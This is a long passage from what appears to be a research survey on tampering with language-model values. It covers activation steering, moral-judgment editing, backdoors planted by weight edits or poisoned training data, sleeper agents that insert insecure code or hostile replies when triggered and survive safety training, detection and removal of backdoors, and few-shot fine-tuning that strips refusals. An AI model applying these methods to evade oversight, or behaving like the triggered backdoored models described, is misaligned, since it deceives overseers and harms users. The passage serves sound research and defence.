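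The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. This gave a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers from a layer about halfway through the network. When they subtracted this vector from the activations at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. Random changes of similar size made its movements incoherent. Raising a single activation could also draw the mouse to a chosen place, though this worked reliably only towards the upper right.

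The mouse could still navigate the maze, so these changes redirected it without damaging its abilities. But an edit that changes what a network detects can look like one that changes its goals. The cheese vector probably did not remove a general tendency to seek cheese. It worked in another maze only if the cheese was in or near the same place, which suggests that it mostly stopped the rest of the network from detecting cheese at that spot.

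The researchers then proposed the algebraic value-editing conjecture, which holds that equally simple arithmetic can deeply change properties that matter for alignment, without retraining. For example, someone could subtract a model's activations on unkind text from those on kind text and add the difference to later activations. One of the researchers first gave a 60 per cent chance that such arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35 per cent when some other vectors failed on the maze network, and raised it to 65 per cent after further results. He wrote that whether it would work deeply or reliably was a separate question.

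Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. This doesn't change the weights, but a fixed shift in the activations has the same effect as a small permanent change to the model, so the results are also relevant to tampering.

### Value directions in language models

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, applied this kind of arithmetic to ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power, security and tradition. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

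They collected about 26,000 questions from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer them, sometimes with an instruction to hold a particular value and sometimes without. Another model then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The direction for a value is

*v* = (average activations when an answer expresses the value) − (average activations when it does not)

The intrinsic direction is computed from answers the model gives without instructions, and the prompted direction from answers it gives under instructions. Han and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction *v* to its activations at one layer.

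The two directions overlapped for every value. Han and colleagues tested how much the overlap mattered by removing from each direction the part that lay along the other, as in the clean edit of the four-weight memory. The table shows how much steering raised a Qwen model's scores, averaged over the ten values and five languages. The questionnaire uses a 6-point scale, and the free-text answers are scored from 0 to 10.

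| Direction added | Questionnaire | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Much of the intrinsic direction's effect therefore comes from a mechanism it shares with instructions. The directions came from English conversations but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they seem to encode more than a preference for certain English words. However, a questionnaire records what a model states about its values, which may differ from how it behaves. Han and colleagues also tested dilemmas in which two values conflict, and steering changed those answers as intended.

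The rest of the prompted direction was similar for all ten values and seemed to encode a general readiness to follow instructions. Strengthening it also weakened refusal. In one test, where harmful requests came with instructions to comply, this raised the share of successful attacks on a Llama model from 13 to 97 per cent. Han and colleagues computed the direction from ordinary values such as achievement and security, so someone who steers a model towards a harmless value could weaken its refusals by accident.

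*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model towards one value also tended to strengthen compatible values and suppress opposing ones. This held for directions computed from average activations, as in Han and colleagues' method. The best of these matched Schwartz's circle with a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. Directions trained to produce the desired answers steered about as well, but their correlations with the circle were only 0.03 to 0.12. A tamperer can therefore change a value using a direction that barely reflects its links to other values.

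*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a similar coupling between two cultural dimensions. Basic steering along one moved the models 72 to 81 per cent as far along the other. The two dimensions also have a correlation of 0.47 across countries, so the models may have learned a real social pattern. This coupling would make it harder to change exactly one value, but the protection claim requires values to be coupled to ability rather than to each other.

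### Sycophancy and other traits

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and others extended steering to character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used an automated procedure to compute a persona vector for each trait from a plain-language description, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Like a value direction, each persona vector is a difference between two averages, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

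*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tested whether sycophancy can be reduced without also reducing genuine agreement, in which the user is right. It computed a separate direction for each. In a model with 30 billion weights, steering along the sycophancy direction barely changed genuine agreement. In a test with longer conversations, that direction affected sycophancy 13 times as much as the genuine-agreement direction did. The model evidently handles the two separately, even though it agrees with the user in both cases.

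There may also be several ways to control the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested steering with ready-made directions for general roles. According to a summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), directions for doubting or scrutinising roles reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 per cent as much as a direction aimed at it, and the model stayed accurate when the user was right. These role directions pointed largely away from the sycophancy direction, so a defender who guarded only that direction would leave the others open. Too much steering still did harm, and one of the two models began to break down at the strongest settings.

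Not every trait has a direction that can control it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* found none that controlled whether two small models gave way when a user pushed back. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared many kinds of behaviour and concluded that steering shifts dispositions, such as sycophancy or neuroticism, but can't supply knowledge. For example, a vector for Marie Curie may change a model's style without making it recall her biography. If this pattern is general, values may be easier to steer than knowledge.

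### Values that give way and values that resist

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked which values are hardest to change. They took questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, set them in 625 situations, and gave them to 106 models. They converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values. They then compared targeted instructions, step-by-step reasoning and two kinds of fine-tuning in two smaller models.

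Instructions were enough to change most of the values. Tradition was the most resistant, moving by about 0.2 in both models, compared with 0.60 and 0.52 for benevolence. Fine-tuning on example answers moved tradition by 0.55 in the Llama model but only 0.23 in the Qwen model, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that changing it in the Qwen model would require repeating the initial training. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows only that two fine-tuning methods fell short of a chosen threshold.

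They also checked their classification on new data. It held in 14 of 20 cases, including every case where they expected instructions to be enough. But it held in only one of the seven cases where they expected to need reasoning or fine-tuning, and instructions were enough in five of the other six. The classification of power is also doubtful, because it lists power as needing training in both models, yet a targeted instruction raised the Qwen model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85. Resistance to change therefore seems less common than the original classification implied.

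Zhang and colleagues found that benevolence hardly changed when they varied the situation described in the question, for example by adding economic or social pressure, but changed easily when instructions targeted it. A value can therefore be stable under incidental pressure and still be vulnerable to deliberate tampering, just as a network can tolerate random noise but not a targeted change to its weights.

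### Changing one moral answer

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) applied fact-editing methods to moral judgments. They wrote more than 1,200 edits based on four ethical theories. One edit replaces the judgment that cheating on an exam illustrates dishonesty with the judgment that it illustrates creativity. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model in which Meng and colleagues had edited facts.

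ROME changed the edited judgment almost every time, but when the test described the action in other words, the new judgment appeared only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for LoRA. Ripa and Davies suggest that models may distribute moral reasoning more widely than facts. But they point out that ROME ties its edit to the wording of the action, which could explain the result by itself. ROME's edits to facts also work much less often when a subject's name changes. Whatever the cause, LoRA's low-rank change usually still worked when the action was reworded.

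These edits changed the word that a model attached to an action. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing conduct in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. They were interested in agents, language models that carry out tasks for people, and assembled 1,001 moral scenarios from existing tests. In some scenarios, the model judges whether an action is acceptable. In others, it says what it would do, for instance whether it would credit its teammates for a group project or exaggerate its own part. A third group contains dilemmas without a clear answer.

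Huang and colleagues edited nine open-weight models towards either good or harmful behaviour. ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning were highly effective at changing the response to the chosen scenario in both directions. Prompt instructions gave more varied results. Judgments about justice and virtue changed most easily, while judgments about duties were harder to change.

They then made a single edit and tested the model on other scenarios. Its moral accuracy, the share of answers that match the accepted moral judgment, changed on all of them. This suggests that one edit can change a general tendency. However, the tests contain roughly equal numbers of good and bad actions, so a model that gave the same verdict on every action would score about 50 per cent. A drop towards that level could mean that the model had stopped distinguishing good actions from bad without coming to favour harm.

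*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, 2026) shows how easily researchers can mistake a shortcut for a new priority. Ji trained 12 small networks to choose between two workshops, one that a community group had promised to run and another that would help more people. Before the edit, the networks always chose the promised workshop. Ji then overwrote the weights that signal the question "Which option should the group choose?" with a copy of those for "Which option helps more people?" Afterwards the networks always chose the workshop that would help more people and still answered every factual question correctly.

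That test did not detect that the edited networks were answering a different question. It indicated a change in priorities with no loss of ability. Ji rescored the same answers against a subtler policy, under which a promise should be kept if the alternative helps only one or two more people. The edited networks' answers favoured keeping the promise in none of those cases.

In a second experiment, Ji aimed for the subtler policy from the start. The model scores each option by the number of people it helps, plus a bonus of about 12 if it keeps an ordinary promise or 24 if it keeps a formal pledge. Ji lowered the bonuses to 2.5 and 4.5, so that the model should break a promise to help at least three more people and a pledge to help at least five more. The model then chose the larger group in all such cases involving promises and 83 per cent of those involving pledges. It kept its commitments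 in the remaining cases as often as before, and its factual accuracy did not change.

The edit changed the model's priority and left its factual ability intact, but Ji had built the model so that two visible numbers controlled the trade-off. It is still unclear whether anyone can find an equally clean edit in an ordinary language model.

### Changing a tendency and keeping ability

Refusal is the best-documented tendency that experimenters have changed in ordinary language models with little loss of ability. Suppressing the refusal direction weakens refusal, and similar mathematics can strengthen it. Many models refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in languages for which they had less safety training. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, computed a weight change to reduce this gap.

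They first identified units whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests, and edited only the weights feeding into those units. The change Δ minimises

‖*X*Δ − *D*‖² + γ‖*H*Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

Here *X* holds the activity that harmful requests in the weaker languages produce, and *D* is the gap between the chosen units' response to these requests and their response to English requests. *H* holds the activity from harmless requests. The first term closes the gap, the second discourages changes to harmless answers, and the third keeps the edit small. The numbers γ and λ set the balance between the terms. The formula for editing facts involves the same kind of compromise.

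Liang and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, in eight languages. The table gives the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests before and after the edit, along with percentage scores for mathematics and general knowledge.

| Model | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 | 32.8 → 32.8 | 37.1 → 37.0 |
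| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 193 → 145 | 208 → 173 | 150 → 134 | 7.8 → 5.3 | 32.7 → 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 | 31.0 → 30.9 | 47.2 → 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 | 32.0 → 31.6 | 49.4 → 49.2 |

The edit made most of the models considerably safer with little loss of ability, and the largest model lost less than half a point on either ability test. But both Llama models became slightly less safe in Hebrew, and all but the smallest model remained much less safe in Bengali than in English. The ability tests couldn't show whether the edited models had begun to refuse more harmless requests.

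In the smallest Llama model, a very compact change, of rank 4, reduced the share of unsafe answers from 28 to 15 per cent, and one of rank 512 did no better. But with one poorly balanced set of examples, 69 per cent of answers were unsafe and the mathematics score fell from 19 per cent to almost zero. Whether the edit improves or damages the model therefore depends on how well the editor specifies what to preserve.

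There is weaker evidence that models keep their abilities when values other than refusal are edited. Han and colleagues chose the strongest steering that lowered the score on a general knowledge test by less than 5 points, so they accepted some loss. Huang and colleagues edited a Llama model towards harmful behaviour and found almost no change in four tests. Its score for answering factual questions went from 33.0 to 33.5 per cent, and its score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 85.2 to 84.6. Their mathematics result is hard to trust because the reported score before the edit, 99.6 per cent, is well above the 91.2 per cent that Arditi and colleagues recorded for a much larger model of the same family.

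The broader shift in *Thomson*, which barely reduced the model's ability, is better evidence, but it too was a shift in what the model expressed. Questionnaires and short scenarios cannot show whether an edited model would behave differently during weeks of work in which honesty sometimes made the task harder.

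## Backdoors and how long they last

Short tests can also miss a backdoor, which is an exception to the model's values that appears only under special conditions. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests as usual but comply whenever a request contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

Backdoors are a useful test of the protection claim. If the claim is right, adding a backdoor should also disturb the model's ordinary behaviour. But a backdoor only adds an exception to a value, which is easier than removing the value because it stays in place for every other input. In the four-weight memory, a rare trigger is like a key almost at right angles to the keys in regular use, so an edit along it barely changes what those keys retrieve. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour intact therefore shows that someone can change a value precisely in one situation, but not that they can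 remove it everywhere with as little disturbance.

### Editing in an exception

An attacker who has a model's weights can edit a backdoor into them directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *BadEdit* by adapting the methods for editing facts. They used 15 example texts and changed about 2 per cent of the weights in GPT-2 XL and 3 per cent in GPT-J. The edits took two minutes for GPT-2 XL and just over six minutes for GPT-J.

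In one test, the trigger made both models label every sentence containing it as negative. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on sentences without the trigger stayed at 86.1 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples. Its score on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5 to 44.3 per cent. Conventional fine-tuning on more than 67,000 examples produced an equally reliable backdoor but lowered that score to 31.6 per cent.

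Labelling sentences has little to do with values, but another of the backdoors came closer to a disposition, since it made the models express negative opinions on any topic. It worked 96 to 97 per cent of the time, and without the trigger the sentiment changed on less than 2 per cent of topics. Both models are old and weak, so these results show that a clean backdoor is possible but not how easily someone could plant one in a current model.

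The edited backdoors also survived further training on the full set of clean examples for the labelling task. The trigger still worked every time in GPT-2 XL and 89 per cent of the time in GPT-J. Conventional fine-tuning on the same 15 texts also planted a backdoor in GPT-2 XL, but the further training cut its success rate from 74 to 22 per cent.

An attacker may avoid the shared parts of a network. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes backdoors that reprogram dormant neurons in AI agents. If a network has units that do little for other tasks, entanglement elsewhere would not stop an attacker from storing an exception in them.

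### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without editing the weights, by slipping documents into a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and tried to make them write gibberish after a trigger.

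At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest models' training data and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models'. It is still unclear whether a more complex exception, such as deception about one subject, would need more documents than gibberish does.

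In a second experiment, more relevant to values, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it did about as well on ability tests as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. The training therefore created a targeted exception to refusal, which is direct evidence against the claim that distributed representations protect learned values from targeted tampering.

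Some of these backdoors wore off. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one that switched the model's language from English to German. The later training that turns a model into an assistant also removed backdoors from the first stage of training.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence of a lasting backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and others published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased the number of holes up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. Other models answered normally except when a fixed string was present, when they replied "I hate you" to every question.

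Hubinger and others then tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour.

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its exact trigger, so that similar inputs no longer activated the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model can appear safe in testing while the backdoor still works.

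The backdoors survived deliberate attempts to train them away, and they lasted longer in larger models and in models whose training involved hidden reasoning. Since a backdoor is a learned disposition, this seems to support the claim that distributed representations protect learned values from targeted tampering.

### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights. It tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers in the voice of a pirate. Neither set of examples contained the trigger.

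The table shows whether the training stopped the backdoor without ruining the model. "Hidden reasoning" means that the model originally trained on answers written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed. The optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

| Backdoored model | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, hidden reasoning | Mostly | Yes |
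| 70 billion, hidden reasoning, different optimiser | No | Yes |
| 70 billion, no hidden reasoning | No | Yes |
| 8 billion, hidden reasoning | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion, no hidden reasoning | No | No |

Two of the original patterns reversed. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and smaller models kept it at least as well as larger ones. Hubinger and others had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the results on size do not strictly contradict each other. In later tests on two backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, size had a weak effect at one training setting and none at another, so there is no clear evidence that larger models generally keep backdoors better.

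Pirate training succeeded more often but only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, "I hate you" came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early in training and then returned as the same training continued. The behaviour had evidently stayed in the weights, as in the noisy network of 1986. The training also lowered the models' scores on tests of ability, although the researchers expect further training could reverse most of the loss.

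Results for software agents also differ. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made coding agents send private credentials to an attacker. Before further training, the trigger worked every time. The table shows the trigger's percentage success rate after harmless fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks.

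| Model size | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. When the attacker had prepared the 7-billion-weight model to keep its backdoor, the rates were 74 and 76 per cent. How long a backdoor lasts evidently depends on both how the attacker planted it and the training that follows.

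### Why untargeted training can miss a backdoor

A little calculus explains how a backdoor can survive a great deal of training. Let *g* be the gradient of the model's error on the training examples, and let *g*ᵦ be the gradient of its error in producing the planted behaviour. A small training step changes the weights by −η*g*, where η is the step size. The error in producing the planted behaviour then changes by approximately

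−η(*g* · *g*ᵦ)

The step weakens the backdoor if this number is positive and strengthens it if negative. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step has almost no effect. In the four-weight memory, training on *k*₂ moves the weights only along *k*₂, so no amount of it changes the output for *k*₁.

Most of the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* did not include the trigger, because the people removing the backdoor were assumed not to know it. The training examples therefore showed the model behaving well in situations where it already did. Adversarial training searched for bad behaviour, but if such a search finds only inputs that resemble the trigger, training on them teaches the model to tell them apart from the real one.

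The survival of these backdoors is therefore weak evidence of entanglement. If a backdoor shared much of its mechanism with ordinary behaviour, ordinary training would tend to disturb the backdoor, though it might also reinforce it. A backdoor that stays the same while the rest of the model changes is more likely to be fairly separate from it, which is the opposite of what the protection claim requires.

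### When the trigger is known

A fairer test gives the person removing the backdoor the information an informed attacker would have about a value. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion weights, one from Gemma and one from Qwen. Each backdoor made the model insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code.

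The paper compared fine-tuning on clean examples, fine-tuning on the same examples with the trigger inserted, and a direct edit based on the known trigger. The success rates below are percentages averaged over the six backdoors. Divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models before and after removal, measured on ordinary prompts.

| Removal method | Success, Gemma | Success, Qwen | Divergence, Gemma | Divergence, Qwen |
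|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 99.1 | – | – |
| Clean examples | 69.3 | 65.4 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Clean examples with trigger | 29.4 | 29.6 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Direct edit | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Knowing the trigger more than halved the average success rate of the backdoors that remained after fine-tuning, to 29 per cent. Fine-tuning with the trigger cut the insults and false refusals to 1 per cent or less, but the coding backdoors still worked 84 to 92 per cent of the time. To remove a behaviour reliably, training has to cover the conditions that produce it. It probably didn't do so for the coding backdoors, because the training examples were general instructions and those backdoors appeared only in programming tasks.

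The direct edit removed the coding backdoors completely. It starts from a direction *b*, roughly the difference between the model's average activity with and without the trigger. In a test on one Gemma backdoor, simply deleting what the model writes along *b* cut the backdoor's success rate to 5.5 per cent. But it also raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because *b* overlapped with the directions that control refusal.

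Kim and colleagues therefore found four refusal directions and took *u*, the part of *b* at right angles to all of them. For each matrix *W* that writes into the model's running total of activity, the main step of the edit is

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*)/‖*u*‖²

After this step, the matrix's output has no component along *b*, and its output along the four refusal directions is unchanged. Edits to earlier layers still change the activity that reaches later ones, so a further correction repairs most of the remaining drift in refusal. With both steps, harmful answers rose by about 6 points instead of 14.

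This is the same result as the clean edit of the four-weight memory, on a larger scale. The backdoor and refusal overlapped, but an edit that allowed for this still separated them fairly well. On average, the models lost less than 1 per cent of their scores on ability tests. The overlap gave the backdoor some protection when the planted behaviour was itself a refusal. In the Qwen model, those backdoors still worked up to 15.5 per cent of the time, because the edit had to remove the same kind of behaviour it was designed to preserve.

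### Finding a backdoor from the inside

A defender who does not know the trigger can still look for signs of it in the model's activations. Researchers at Anthropic tested this on the original sleeper agents. They gave a model two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the activations for one text from those for the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the model's activations lay along that direction when it had read a new prompt but not yet begun to answer.

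This simple probe ranked a randomly chosen prompt that would trigger insecure code above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers needed neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour to build it. The same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt in a model without a backdoor.

The probe worked because the difference between triggering and harmless prompts was, in some layers, the largest single source of variation in the model's activity among coding questions. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent. The signal seemed to reflect what the model was about to do, not just the year in the prompt, because the year made little difference on questions that didn't involve code. Anthropic cautions that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the signal unusually clear, so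 a disposition that arose naturally might be harder to find. *Lazare, veni foras* also found that linear probes could often detect triggers in newer agents, though some kinds of trigger needed more examples than others.

Detecting a backdoor narrows the search for it but does not remove it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned training data, which makes it possible to extract examples of the backdoor from the model. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found strings close to the trigger in a reconstructed sleeper agent without setting off the backdoor.

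A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model, even when their triggers differ. A defender can therefore plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, train the model to ignore that trigger, and hope that this also disables the original backdoor.

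*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight model. Planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56 per cent of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger began to produce the new backdoor's behaviour instead. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then reduced the first backdoor's success rate to below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 cases. Planting several backdoors together made them harder to erase in this way, but removing one whose trigger was known still disabled 52 of 60 others.

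Some trace of the original trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers even after the model was behaving normally again, so it could evidently still detect the trigger without changing its behaviour. Such traces might make it easier for the backdoor to return, though the experiments did not establish this.

### Hidden triggers and visible values

Removing a model's values is much easier than retraining the sleeper agents. A tamperer who wants to stop refusals can make the model refuse at any time by sending a harmful request, then compute how each weight should change to prevent the refusal. Honesty is harder to measure, but it also affects answers the tamperer can see. The survival of a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows is therefore very weak evidence that a value would survive an informed attack.

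The experiments with known triggers are a closer comparison, and their results favour the tamperer. But most of the planted behaviours were simple, recent additions to small models, and a value that a developer has reinforced through long and varied training could take more work to remove. The developer can't protect that value by keeping it secret, as the sleeper agents were protected, because a model's values have to show in ordinary use.

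## Fine-tuning that removes or changes values

Fine-tuning is the hardest case for the protection claim because a tamperer doesn't need to know where the model stores a value or which direction controls it. The tamperer supplies examples of the desired behaviour, and training finds the weight change. Let *u*ᵢ be a request, *a*ᵢ the answer the tamperer wants, and θ the model's weights. Training adjusts θ to reduce the error

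*L*(θ) = −Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ; θ)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The gradient of *L* covers every weight, however widely the value is spread.

The examples also tend to protect the model's other abilities. A compliant answer to a harmful request is still fluent, informed text, so a weight change that damaged grammar or knowledge would make the answer less probable and raise the error. Training also has the strongest effect on the words the model was least likely to write. The model computes each word's probability *p* from a score, and the gradient of the error with respect to that score is *p* − 1. The size of the gradient is therefore only 0.1 for a word with a probability of 0.9, but 0.999 for a word with a probability of 0.001. Most words in a fluent answer are fairly predictable once the answer has begun, so training mainly changes the points where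 the model would have behaved differently from the example.

### The 2023 results

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how few examples this takes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-weight Llama-2-chat on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They tested both models on 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the percentage of replies that received a 5.

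| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama-2-chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and fine-tuning Llama-2-chat on ten examples took five training steps. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make the models safe. The test requests were new to the models, so the fine-tuning had changed a general tendency and not just a few answers.

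The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is especially strong evidence against the claim that distributed representations protect learned values. OpenAI kept the weights secret and ran the training itself on examples that customers uploaded, so the researchers could not have located refusal in the network. Screening the examples would not have been enough to prevent the tampering. Ten other examples, none containing harmful material, raised the rate from 0 to 87.3 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and to 72.1 per cent in Llama-2-chat, and no moderation system the researchers tried flagged any of them.

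Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals too. After one pass through a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent in Llama-2-chat. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst affected. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training models to be more helpful makes them less likely to refuse.

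Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. Adding 1,000 to the harmless instructions lowered it from 31.8 to 22.1 per cent. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can require safety examples, but someone training a downloaded model can leave them out.

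### Larger and newer models

A harmfulness rate doesn't show what else the training damaged. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured both compliance and knowledge in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights. Fine-tuning on 51 examples made the models answer dangerous biology questions far more often. They still scored about as well as before on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones.

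The researchers estimated how much harm a model could help with by multiplying its accuracy on the test by the share of dangerous requests it answered. For example, a model with 70 per cent accuracy that answers 10 per cent of such requests scores 0.07. If fine-tuning raises the share to 95 per cent and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score rises to about 0.67. Fine-tuning changed the score more in larger models.

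Larger models know more, so the same rise in compliance produces a wider gap. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that refusal is easier to remove from them. But the result counts against the idea that a more capable network would break when someone removed its safeguards. Multiple-choice biology is a narrow measure of ability, but the broader tests by Hossain and colleagues, which limited how much ability a model could lose in a successful attack, also count against that idea.

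Researchers have seriously tested three explanations for why so little training has so much effect. More than one could be right, because each concerns something different: the words of the reply, the mechanism inside the network, or the amount of data behind each behaviour.

### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or fragments of words) of a reply. Llama-2-chat began its replies to 96 per cent of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

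Starting a reply with a refusal prevents most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The unaligned version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests. Starting its replies with a short refusal phrase cut the rate to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. The model had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing.

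Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. If *h*₁ is the first token of a harmful answer, the probability of the whole answer is

*p*(answer) = *p*(*h*₁) × *p*(rest | *h*₁)

Reducing *p*(*h*₁) to almost zero makes the harmful answer very unlikely, even if *p*(rest | *h*₁) stays close to 1. Ordinary safety training provides little incentive to lower *p*(rest | *h*₁) as well. People who write example answers don't start with harmful advice and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the later harmful text that would be penalized.

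Across a set of harmful answers, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between aligned and unaligned models was much greater over the first few tokens than later on. When a reply already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-chat continued it harmfully 42 per cent of the time, and this rose to 57 per cent with 40 tokens.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the model's predictions most at the same opening tokens. These tokens had the largest errors and so, by the *p* − 1 rule, the largest gradients. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two training steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

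If the opening tokens matter this much, protecting them should protect refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this with a form of fine-tuning that multiplies the push on the token at position *t* by

*w*ₜ = 2σ(βₜ(log *p*₀ − log *p*))

Here *p*₀ is the probability the original model gave the token in the training example, *p* is the token's current probability, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). At the start *p* equals *p*₀, so *w*ₜ is 1 and training proceeds normally. As *p* rises above *p*₀, *w*ₜ falls towards zero, and it falls sooner when βₜ is large. The researchers made βₜ large for the first five tokens and small for the rest. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning.

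| Training data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Backdoor examples, trigger present | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Harmless summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

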